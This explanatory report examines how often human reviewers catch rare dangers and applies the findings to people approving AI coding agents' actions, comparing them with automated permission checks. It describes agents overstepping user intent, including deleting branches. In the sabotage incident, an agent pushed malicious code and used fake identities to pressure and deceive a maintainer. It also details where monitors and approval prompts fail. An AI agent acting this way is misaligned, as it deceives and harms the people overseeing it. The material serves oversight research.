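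### Why people miss rare targets

TIP also makes threats appear more often, which matters because people are worse at finding things they seldom see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

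A leading explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they call something a target (a shift in criterion) and also give up sooner on images where they have found nothing. A more suspicious attitude fixes only the first problem. A reviewer who stops reading a script before the dangerous line will miss it, however little evidence they would have needed to object to it.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by a very large 1.8 standardised units, with no reliable change in sensitivity.

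This shift can be sensible for the person searching. Suppose that Wolfe's volunteers raised false alarms on 5% of empty images when targets were common. If their sensitivity stayed the same, their false alarm rate must have fallen to about 0.5% when their miss rate rose to 30%. In 10,000 images with 100 targets, they would then make 30 misses and about 47 false alarms. At their earlier rates, they would have made 7 misses and 495 false alarms. Being more reluctant to report a target produces far fewer mistakes in total, and it is the wrong choice only because a missed bomb is much worse than a needless search.

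Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which radiologists and US airport security officers also showed it, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. But they note that laboratory studies with radiologists and clinical images have had mixed results.

It is less clear how strong the effect is outside the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Many real reviewers get no such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate their reluctance to report a target. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias. But most experiments used a prevalence of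 2% to 5%, and very few went below 1%, so any estimate of the effect when one command in 10,000 is harmful is mostly a guess.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback into long periods of rare targets without it. This also raised false alarms, as expected if it mainly made people more suspicious.

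TIP works on a similar principle. In the four-month airport trial, about one image in 45 contained a planted threat, far more often than real bombs and guns appear. TIP's feedback, unlike the usual laboratory kind, tells screeners when they have just caught or missed a planted threat. This probably reminds them that there is something to find. The planting and feedback help security but complicate measurement. If a company plants items for a month, measures a catch rate and then stops, its reviewers may again become more reluctant to flag items, so the measured rate will hold only if the planting continues.

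Planting errors is not always the best use of reviewers' time. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases into a screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

### Breast screening with real cancers

People who know they are in an experiment may behave differently than they would at work, where a mistake could be fatal. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues avoided this problem by using records from a trial in the English breast-screening programme. The records cover 1,069,566 women and 360 experts, two of whom examined each woman's mammograms. The experts' decisions could be checked against the cancers that were found later.

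An expert's chance of detecting a cancer did not change measurably while assessing 200 women's cases in a row without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women the expert wanted to recall for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Like the airport screeners, the experts had become quicker and more reluctant to object, but here the change seems to have been harmless. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts started out so cautious that the women they stopped recalling had only minimal signs of cancer.

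That explanation would also account for a different result in Norway. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 610,104 women there, in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but detected cancers fell by 5%. The harm from raising the criterion depends on where the reviewer starts. A programmer who already approves nearly everything can raise it much less without harm than a doctor who recalls one woman in twenty.

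In the English data, screening found 81% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed at screening or within the next three years (8,761 of 10,807). This figure combines the work of two experts, so it isn't one reader's catch rate, and some of the remaining cancers may not have been visible at screening. It is still a respectable result, given that only about 1% of the women had cancer.

### Scientific papers with inserted errors

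Scientific peer reviewers usually have hours rather than seconds, and they look for faults in reasoning. In 2008, Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* gives the number of reviewers as 607. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, or about 30%.

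Reviewers also seem to have differed a great deal in skill or effort. For the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors. It would be no more than about 1.4 if all reviewers were equally good and found each error independently.

Time pressure does not obviously explain the low average. The review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found one trial that measured how long reviewers took. They spent about 109 minutes on a manuscript without training and 117 minutes with it. The review also combined four trials of training, with 616 reviewers in total. The training, which included workshops, self-study packages, mentoring and feedback on earlier reviews, did not improve the quality of the reports on average. Results differed between the trials and the combined estimate is imprecise, so a modest benefit is still possible.

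The 30% figure probably makes reviewers look worse than they are. A reviewer who finds two fatal errors in a paper has reason to reject it and little reason to list seven more, and a journal mainly needs the reviewer to find one. Similarly, a programmer needs only one good reason to block a dangerous command. A test with several planted errors per item should therefore also count how many items reviewers would have stopped.

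Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only 20% of the reporting deficiencies in real randomised trials. I think the gap between 20% and 30% is weak evidence for this, because a missing detail in a report is easier to overlook and often less important than a major error of method.

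### Program code with known flaws

Code review, in which one programmer checks another's changes before they go into use, is the closest of these tasks to supervising a coding agent. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment in which 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. They did not know that the study was about security.

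Each person's code contained one of two flaws, both of which arose because the program didn't check what users typed in. One allowed SQL injection, a textbook attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. The other let a user gain an unintended benefit by entering a negative number. Of the 80 people given the SQL flaw, 65% found it, compared with only 21% of the 66 given the other flaw.

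Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 reviewers) | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Negative number (66 reviewers) | 14 | 7 | 45 |

The warning helped nearly half of the people who had missed the SQL flaw but only 13% of those who had missed the other flaw. Most of the first group apparently knew the flaw and had not been looking for it. Eight people in the second group said they had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability. Even a reviewer who knows that something is wrong can stop looking after finding a different problem.

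A second experiment tested a milder instruction. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people 160 lines of code with two flaws. The code wrote users' passwords and email addresses into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Some people received no special instructions, while the others were told that the researchers were interested in security problems.

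| Instructions | Found the password log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code review | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |

One sentence of instruction therefore had a bigger effect than anything in the airport studies. Some of the people who missed the password log said they had been thinking about other things, like the code's structure and readability. Three people who missed MD5 did not think it was their job to find it.

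Two of the groups that were told to look for security problems also had a checklist. One list had 22 items, and the other had only seven, all relevant to this code. Neither list reliably improved on the instruction alone, which is surprising for the short one because it nearly gave the answer away. This result suggests that once people were looking for security problems, they mostly lacked the knowledge to recognise them. Among those who had the instruction but no checklist, lack of knowledge or experience was the most common explanation for missing MD5.

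The instruction changed what the code reviewers were looking for, which probably explains why it worked when telling people to be on high alert did nothing in Mackworth's clock experiments. Mackworth's participants already knew exactly what to look for and could only try harder. A programmer checking whether an agent's command will do the job may likewise not be asking whether it will do damage, so a prompt with that question could help. It might help less by the five-hundredth prompt, which the code-review experiment didn't test because each participant reviewed only one piece of code.

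The experiment's main results count the flaws people found but give no false alarm rate, so they can't show whether the instruction improved people's judgement or also made them object to more harmless code. The catch rates may also be too high, because careless reviewers were probably more likely to drop out. Of the 522 people who opened the study, 357 did not finish, and the researchers removed another 15, including people who had left no comments.

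### What moves the catch rate

The tasks differ too much for a strict ranking, but the range is striking.

| Reviewers | What they had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Airport screeners at a checkpoint | Planted images of threats | 87% |
| Pairs of breast-screening experts | Cancers known within three years | 81% |
| Medical peer reviewers | Major errors inserted in a paper | 29–33% |
| Developers looking for security problems | Two planted flaws | 46% and 61% |
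| Developers doing an ordinary review | The same two flaws | 3% and 21% |

Airport screeners and breast-screening experts do well, probably because they have a narrow task, train for it and know that finding the target is their job. Peer reviewers and developers have to notice many different kinds of fault. Approving an agent's commands involves short decisions, as baggage screening does, but the possible dangers are as open-ended as in code review. I therefore expect catch rates closer to the bottom of the table than the top, at least for people with no security training.

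Time on the task matters less in these field studies than the laboratory work suggests. Detection usually falls by a few percentage points or not at all, except when the pace is high. Part of the reason may be that the screeners worked in short sessions or could stop early, and that the breast-screening experts chose their own pace and breaks. Knowing what to look for can raise detection by 40 points. A simulated overseer with a carefully fitted fatigue curve would still leave out this larger effect if it always read commands with their dangers in mind.

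It would also need to vary from one reviewer to the next, and measuring this variation takes many planted items. Latscha and colleagues note that airports usually assess a screener's TIP performance once they have at least 20 planted images over six months. With 20 images, a screener who catches 80% of threats has about a one-in-five chance of scoring at least as well as one who catches 92%. This would be very unlikely with 287 planted images, the number that the average screener saw in the longer sessions of the four-month trial. A company that plants one dangerous command a week in each programmer's work would need more than five years to collect that many.

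## Tests and usage records of people approving AI agents' actions

Measuring how well a particular programmer spots dangerous commands would take years if a tester planted one a week. A tester who only needs an average can instead test many people with one planted command each. Anthropic did this in 2026 to compare people with Claude Code's auto mode. The study is probably the most direct measurement yet of how often people stop an AI agent's dangerous actions. There is also evidence from a browser game, usage records and a real sabotage attempt, some of it more favourable to human reviewers.

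### One dangerous prompt per person

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command never ran anything dangerous.

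The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including nearly all those the testers stopped. With so many testers, the margin of error for the human figure is only about two percentage points either way.

People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. In relative terms, people's decline was much steeper than that of airport screeners. But the low starting point matters more for a safety estimate, because even if breaks kept everyone at their early level, people would still let through about 83% of the dangerous commands that reached them.

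The decline could come from fatigue or from growing trust in the agent, because 50 harmless prompts can produce both. A break halfway through the session would help separate them, since rest should reverse fatigue but leave trust largely unchanged. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late, unless the study chose its position at random.

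Because each tester saw only one planted command, the study also can't show how much testers differed. Suppose an agent tries ten dangerous commands in one session. If every tester has a 13.6% chance of stopping each one, all ten get through in about 23% of sessions (0.864¹⁰). If 13.6% of testers always read the prompts and the rest never do, all ten get through in 86% of sessions. Both groups would have produced the same result in Anthropic's study. To show which group a simulated overseer should be modeled on, the study would have needed a second planted command for at least some testers.

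### How well the result applies to ordinary work

The testers had little to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a programmer whose own database is at risk, especially if they wanted to finish a paid session. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them look better than ordinary users. Real accidents often look like ordinary work. Anthropic describes an incident at its own offices in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a remote copy of a project. It is hard to say whether the low stakes or the other two features biased the results more.

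Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for the testers, so their sensitivity can't be calculated from the 13.6% alone. If they rejected about 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which Claude Code users reject prompts in general, their sensitivity was about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6% of harmless prompts too, their sensitivity was zero and they were rejecting prompts at random. The difference matters because making people more suspicious helps only if they can recognise danger when they look for it.

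Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default for several of its plans. The choice of planted commands affects both figures. Auto mode compares each action with what the user asked for, so a dangerous command unrelated to the task should be one of the easier ones for it to catch. The programmer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. But he noted that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it protects against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

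### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

People did far better in a browser game where they approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs of the game. About 34% of the commands were threats. The game warned players about them, and the average player missed a third of the threats.

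Players also blocked many harmless commands, including three that they blocked between 43% and 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five harmless commands. Some players blocked every command, and 7% approved every command they saw.

The average player's catch rate of about 67% is five times that of Anthropic's testers. The gap is wider for commands similar to the ones Anthropic planted, which were clearly dangerous, because players caught 88% of the most obviously destructive commands. Many testers could therefore probably have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it. Code reviewers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues likewise found far more security flaws after a one-sentence instruction to look for security problems.

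A difference in how readily people object could explain much of the gap. Players expected threats, and one in every three commands was a threat. Each tester had no warning and saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, the conditions that produce the low-prevalence effect. Suppose that a player who catches 67% of threats also wrongly blocks 25% of harmless commands, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1. Someone with the same sensitivity who blocks only 1.4% of harmless commands would catch 13.6% of dangerous ones. The 25% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that the same person could plausibly produce both results.

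The testers may also have read fewer of the prompts, because each one interrupted their coding work, whereas the players had nothing to do but judge commands. The game also froze for a few seconds after a mistake, which gave players immediate feedback and a reason to avoid mistakes. The players had chosen to play a game about the security of AI agents, and many probably found it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, so they may have known more about the subject than the average Claude Code user.

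Players' catch rate is therefore better evidence of how well people can spot threats when they are looking for them than of how well they do so at work. scalex.dev acknowledges that real threats are much rarer than those in the game. Few people would keep up the assumed 25% false alarm rate at work, and a simulated overseer that copied the game's catch rate without its false alarms would be much better than a real one.

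Longer and more realistic work seems to give results closer to Anthropic's. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice that their coding agent was carrying out a hidden harmful task.

### How good the automated check is

The comparison between people and auto mode depends on how the dangerous actions arise. In an earlier account of the system, Anthropic described testing it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes any that everyone overlooked.

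In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated check had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine maintenance, many of which left it unclear exactly what the agent should change. A user might ask it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computer cluster where other people's jobs have similar names. Fixed rules defined which jobs the agent could cancel, and a language model judged each action against them. A person who rechecked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

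| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| The 160 that the check examined | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

The first row is worse because auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project folder without a check. Anthropic reasons that users can review and undo such edits later. In this test, some of the files controlled the systems the agent was supposed to maintain, so editing them had the same effect as running a command.

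In the second row, the check blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it examined and 32% of the safe ones, so it essentially could not tell them apart on these tasks. Ji and colleagues note that the agent retried some blocked commands, which inflated the false alarms. They also stress that they designed the test to be hard and that its results are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They ran it in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the check more information about the projects it protects.

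The check's miss rate therefore varies enormously with the kind of danger.

| Dangerous actions | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 6% |
| 1,053 commands planted in front of testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases of agents overstepping | 17% |
| 91 unsafe actions after ambiguous requests | 70% |

Nobody tested people on the tasks in the last row, and people might do better than auto mode's check. The check has access to the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' output. This makes it harder for a hostile web page or a persuasive agent to manipulate it into approving an action, but it also prevents the check from looking up who owns a job, which the user may already know. This knowledge helps only if the user reads the prompt, because a person who approves nearly everything would still miss most of these actions.

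Auto mode did much better when Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, tested it against hidden malicious instructions. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models running auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without the additional safeguards, so the test mostly shows that the models themselves resisted these attacks.

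In its earlier account, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Auto mode's check misses 17% of dangerous actions, so whether it improves safety depends on the reviewer it replaces. It is worse than a person who catches more than 83% of dangerous actions and far better than one who catches 13.6%.

### Why approval logs cannot give a catch rate

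Companies have far more records of ordinary approvals than of planted commands. Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

The share of prompts that a user rejects depends on three quantities:

Rejection rate = prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

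Suppose 1 in 1,000 commands is harmful and a user rejects 3% of all prompts. The false alarm rate must be 2.9% if the user catches every harmful command and 3.0% if the user catches none. The approval log would look the same in both cases because harmful commands are too rare to affect it. A rejection rate limits the catch rate only when harmful commands are more common than rejections. If 5% of commands were harmful, someone who rejected 3% of all commands could catch at most 60% of the harmful ones.

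A very high approval rate is not by itself a sign of inattention. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a system called Auto-review, in which a second AI agent judges requests to act outside a protected area of the computer. Auto-review approves around 99% of these requests, a higher share than people approve in Claude Code, even though an AI reviewer does not get bored in the way people do.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. They probably don't agree to everything out of habit, then. But a user may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the 39%, like the 3%, doesn't measure the share of problems that users catch.

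Plans are also easier to judge than commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how existing systems ask for approval. Plans and before-and-after views of a file give users the most information, but the prompts users see most often are raw commands on a single line. The format of the request could therefore explain part of the difference in rejection rates. An experiment could test this by planting the same harmful step in a plan for some users and in a command for others.

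*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, gives another reason to be careful with logs. It notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. It also raises the question of what a denial means when the agent can do the same thing another way. If a user rejects a dangerous command and then approves a different one with the same effect, a test that scores each prompt separately would count the rejection as a catch even though the harm still happens.

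### Standing permissions and sessions without prompts

Many actions never reach a reviewer because users have written rules that let the agent run certain commands without approval. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had such a rule. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules almost as broad in practice. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. OpenAI found similarly broad rules among a sizable minority of its own staff who used Codex.

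A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026), which reports an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. They may have learned to trust it, but they may also be giving it longer tasks, where frequent prompts are more of a nuisance.

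Sessions without prompts lower coverage. Suppose harmful actions are spread evenly over all sessions and a quarter of the sessions have no prompts. Even a perfect reviewer would miss 25% of the harmful actions. At the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured, 90% would get through (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.864), compared with 86% if every session had prompts. Requiring prompts in every session would therefore help a lot if people reviewed them well, but very little at the measured rate. It might even lower that rate, since people who now avoid the prompts would see many more of them.

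The same weaknesses appear in reports of actual damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents caused with users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files; at least six involved both. These numbers don't measure how risky either practice is, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without damage, but they suggest that a model of human review should include the decision to stop reviewing.

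Such a decision could also depend on the number of prompts. In the capacity models of a tiring reviewer, an extra prompt makes the reviewer slightly worse at judging the next one. In practice, an extra prompt may also lead the user to write a standing rule, which reduces the catch rate to zero for every command it covers. A simulated overseer could include a small chance, after each harmless prompt, that the user switches off future prompts of the same kind. If that chance were 1%, about 39% of users would have done so after 50 harmless prompts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

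### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, meant a severity score of at least 7 out of 10. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

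These sessions involved real projects, a clear advantage over the study with paid testers. However, Anthropic did not assign people to the two modes, so the users and their tasks may have differed. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall (0.72 sessions per 1,000, compared with 0.63). There is no particular reason to think the flagging was this uneven, but such a difference would be consistent with the published figures.

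The gap in serious harm between manual approval and auto mode is also smaller than the study with paid testers would suggest. Testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands, compared with 11% for auto mode. If these rates held in real use and the sessions were otherwise alike, serious harm would be almost eight times as common with manual approval, but in the flagged sessions it was about 2.6 times as common.

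Auto mode may miss more in real use, or people may be more careful with their own projects. If auto mode misses 17% of dangerous actions, as it did in Anthropic's 52 real cases, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that people miss about 45% and catch about 55%. This estimate is fragile because the two groups of sessions could differ in many ways. But it is a reason to try a range of catch rates in a simulated overseer, with 13.6% towards the lower end.

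### A sabotage attempt that people stopped

Human reviewers sometimes catch an AI agent that is trying to deceive them. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran agents on a hacking exercise with access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions there in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

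Reuters (2026) identified the first person to raise the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who had been looking for projects to contribute to. He posted a warning on the project's page. The agent denied the accusation from its own account and from a second one under the name of an invented German engineer. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He stood by his warning after asking Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which confirmed his suspicion. The project's creator eventually rejected the code "for security reasons".

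This shows that people can stop a deliberate attack by a capable AI agent, even when it argues back, but it can't show how often they would. Conditions were also much better for careful review than at a permission prompt. Demir had no task that depended on the agent's code, and he was not working through a queue of approvals. AISI says a member of the public opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment, which few programmers would do for a routine command. The code would also have stayed out of the project if nobody had acted, whereas a programmer at a permission prompt has to approve the action before work can continue.

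Luck also played a part, because Demir was not the project's assigned reviewer. Without his warning, the maintainer would have faced the agent's fake supporters alone. AISI concluded that some of the attempts had come close to succeeding and that alert people, not technical safeguards, had stopped them. An organisation can't count on help from strangers in its safety estimate unless it can ensure that the help will be available.

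Demir reached the right verdict and then came under pressure to withdraw it. The usual models of a reviewer leave out this second step. In FALCON and in Turan's model, the reviewer judges each item once and the verdict stands. If a reviewer spots half of all malicious changes but an agent can talk them out of 40% of their objections, the catch rate falls from 50% to 30%. A test that ends with the first verdict would miss this loss, so a simulated overseer for AI control would need to face an agent that replies to objections.

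## Studies of over-trust and lost skill

Over-trust and lost skill can both build up over months. A test that lasts one session, like Anthropic's study with paid testers, can at most detect the start of over-trust and cannot measure lost skill. Psychologists use the term *automation complacency* for poor monitoring of a machine that normally works, and *automation bias* for accepting a machine's wrong suggestions. Much of the evidence on both comes from flight simulators and hospitals.

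### A machine that never changes

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the classic experiment on complacency, which used a simple flight simulation. The 24 adult participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and managed the fuel in several tanks, while a computer monitored four meters and corrected malfunctions. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

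Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half of the participants, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 malfunctions in every block for six people and 9 for another six. For the other half, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Both halves therefore had to find an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block that the computer had missed.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments with 40 people in total. People watched meters with the help of a computer whose reliability either changed or stayed constant. Both groups had done well when they watched the meters without the computer's help. With its help, the groups did not differ reliably in the first block, but a gap appeared after about 20 minutes. After the fourth block, people with the changing computer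 caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate of those with the unchanging computer stayed low. When people had no task except monitoring, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability changed.

Complacency in this experiment therefore depended mostly on where people directed their attention. This is a problem for programmers, who have their own work to do while an agent asks for approval. Staff who only review alerts should be less prone to this kind of complacency, though they can still get bored.

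People whose computer missed seven malfunctions per block were no more careful than people whose computer missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues think people form an early view of a machine that behaves consistently and then stop questioning that view. With only six people at each level, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference. But the main result is still a problem for any model in which trust depends only on a machine's average record, because the groups it compared used machines with the same average.

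For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. People used to the unchanging computer then improved, but never caught up with the others. They had received little warning from their earlier mistakes, because a malfunction that everyone missed disappeared after ten seconds. A failure can quickly destroy trust if someone notices it, but programmers who approve a harmful command may also see nothing wrong at the time.

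### Wrong advice in medicine

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists an AI system's suggested ratings for 50 mammograms and asked them to rate the mammograms themselves. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

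The gap of 35 to 60 percentage points overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct ones presumably helped. A radiologist who saw no suggestion would probably have scored in between. Even so, experience protected radiologists from wrong suggestions much less than one might hope.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared readings of 20 brain scans with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), and some of the AI system's markings were false alarms.

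| Readers | Called these scans unremarkable without AI | With false AI markings |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so luck may partly explain the very experienced readers' results. Over-trust produced false alarms in this study because the AI system was warning of danger. A coding agent's request for permission implies that the command is safe, so the same deference leads reviewers to approve harmful commands. An automated check that flags too many commands could instead lead a trusting reviewer to reject safe ones.

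According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers had not yet tested whether generative models make automation bias worse. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, doctors training in breast imaging saw a language model's estimates, some of them wrong. An answer counted as biased if it matched a wrong estimate. On its own, this rule also counts mistakes the doctors would have made unaided, so measuring over-trust properly requires a comparison with unaided answers.

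### Did people oversee the model or copy it?

Over-trust also complicates one of the best-known results in scalable oversight. In the 2022 experiment *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people with an unreliable AI assistant did better than both the assistant alone and people without it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations to find out why.

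On factual questions, people who got the answer right had sent the assistant fewer messages than people who got it wrong (an average of 4.5, compared with 5.6). Accuracy was highest among people who sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and copied the assistant's answers to the rest.

With this strategy, the pair can outscore either partner alone without any real oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the rest, for an expected score of 55. The model gets 65% right on both kinds of question. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the other 60, the pair scores 79 (40 + 0.65 × 60). The person catches none of the model's 21 mistakes on those 60 questions. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the pair does no better than the model alone.

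The number of messages is weak evidence for this account, because people ask more about questions they find difficult. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in the other half of the 2022 experiment, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time, and had little knowledge of their own to rely on. The strategy may therefore explain some of the gains on factual questions, but it does not explain all of the experiment's results.

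Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using questions that people could seldom answer unaided. In the first, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 before choosing between two answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Another group also saw the model's arguments for each answer and scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the model alone.

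The main experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers in the UK answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first stated how confident they were in each of two answers. They then saw the answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they research to check its answer.

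People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants spent about 16 hours each on research and, on average, did no better than if they had copied all of GPT-4's answers.

People may have caught some of GPT-4's errors despite the overall score. Someone who overturned 30% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 11% of its right ones would also score 74%, but would introduce about as many errors as they corrected.

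### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

On average, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants often treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One said they leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

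Some of this reasoning is sound. Suppose a reviewer starts out 75% confident in an answer, and research turns up contrary evidence for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The reviewer's confidence should rise to about 83% if they find nothing and fall to about 27% if they find contrary evidence. Across all wrong answers, a reviewer who weighs the evidence correctly should end up about 60% confident on average, down from 75%.

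An average rise in confidence on wrong answers is therefore good evidence of a bias, and a stronger result than the low overall score. But GPT-4 got only 12 of the 48 questions wrong, and online information about those 12 may have been unusually misleading. Participants' confidence also rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right, so their research was of some use.

The list of suggested questions may have failed because it came from the same model that had made the mistake. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions the model had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

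Recchia and colleagues stress that their results concern two simple aids and are limited evidence about scalable oversight in general. Their participants were not lawyers or surgeons, whereas many programmers know their own code well. The models are also several generations old. A newer model would make fewer mistakes on these questions, but then participants would find it even harder to do better than by copying its answers.

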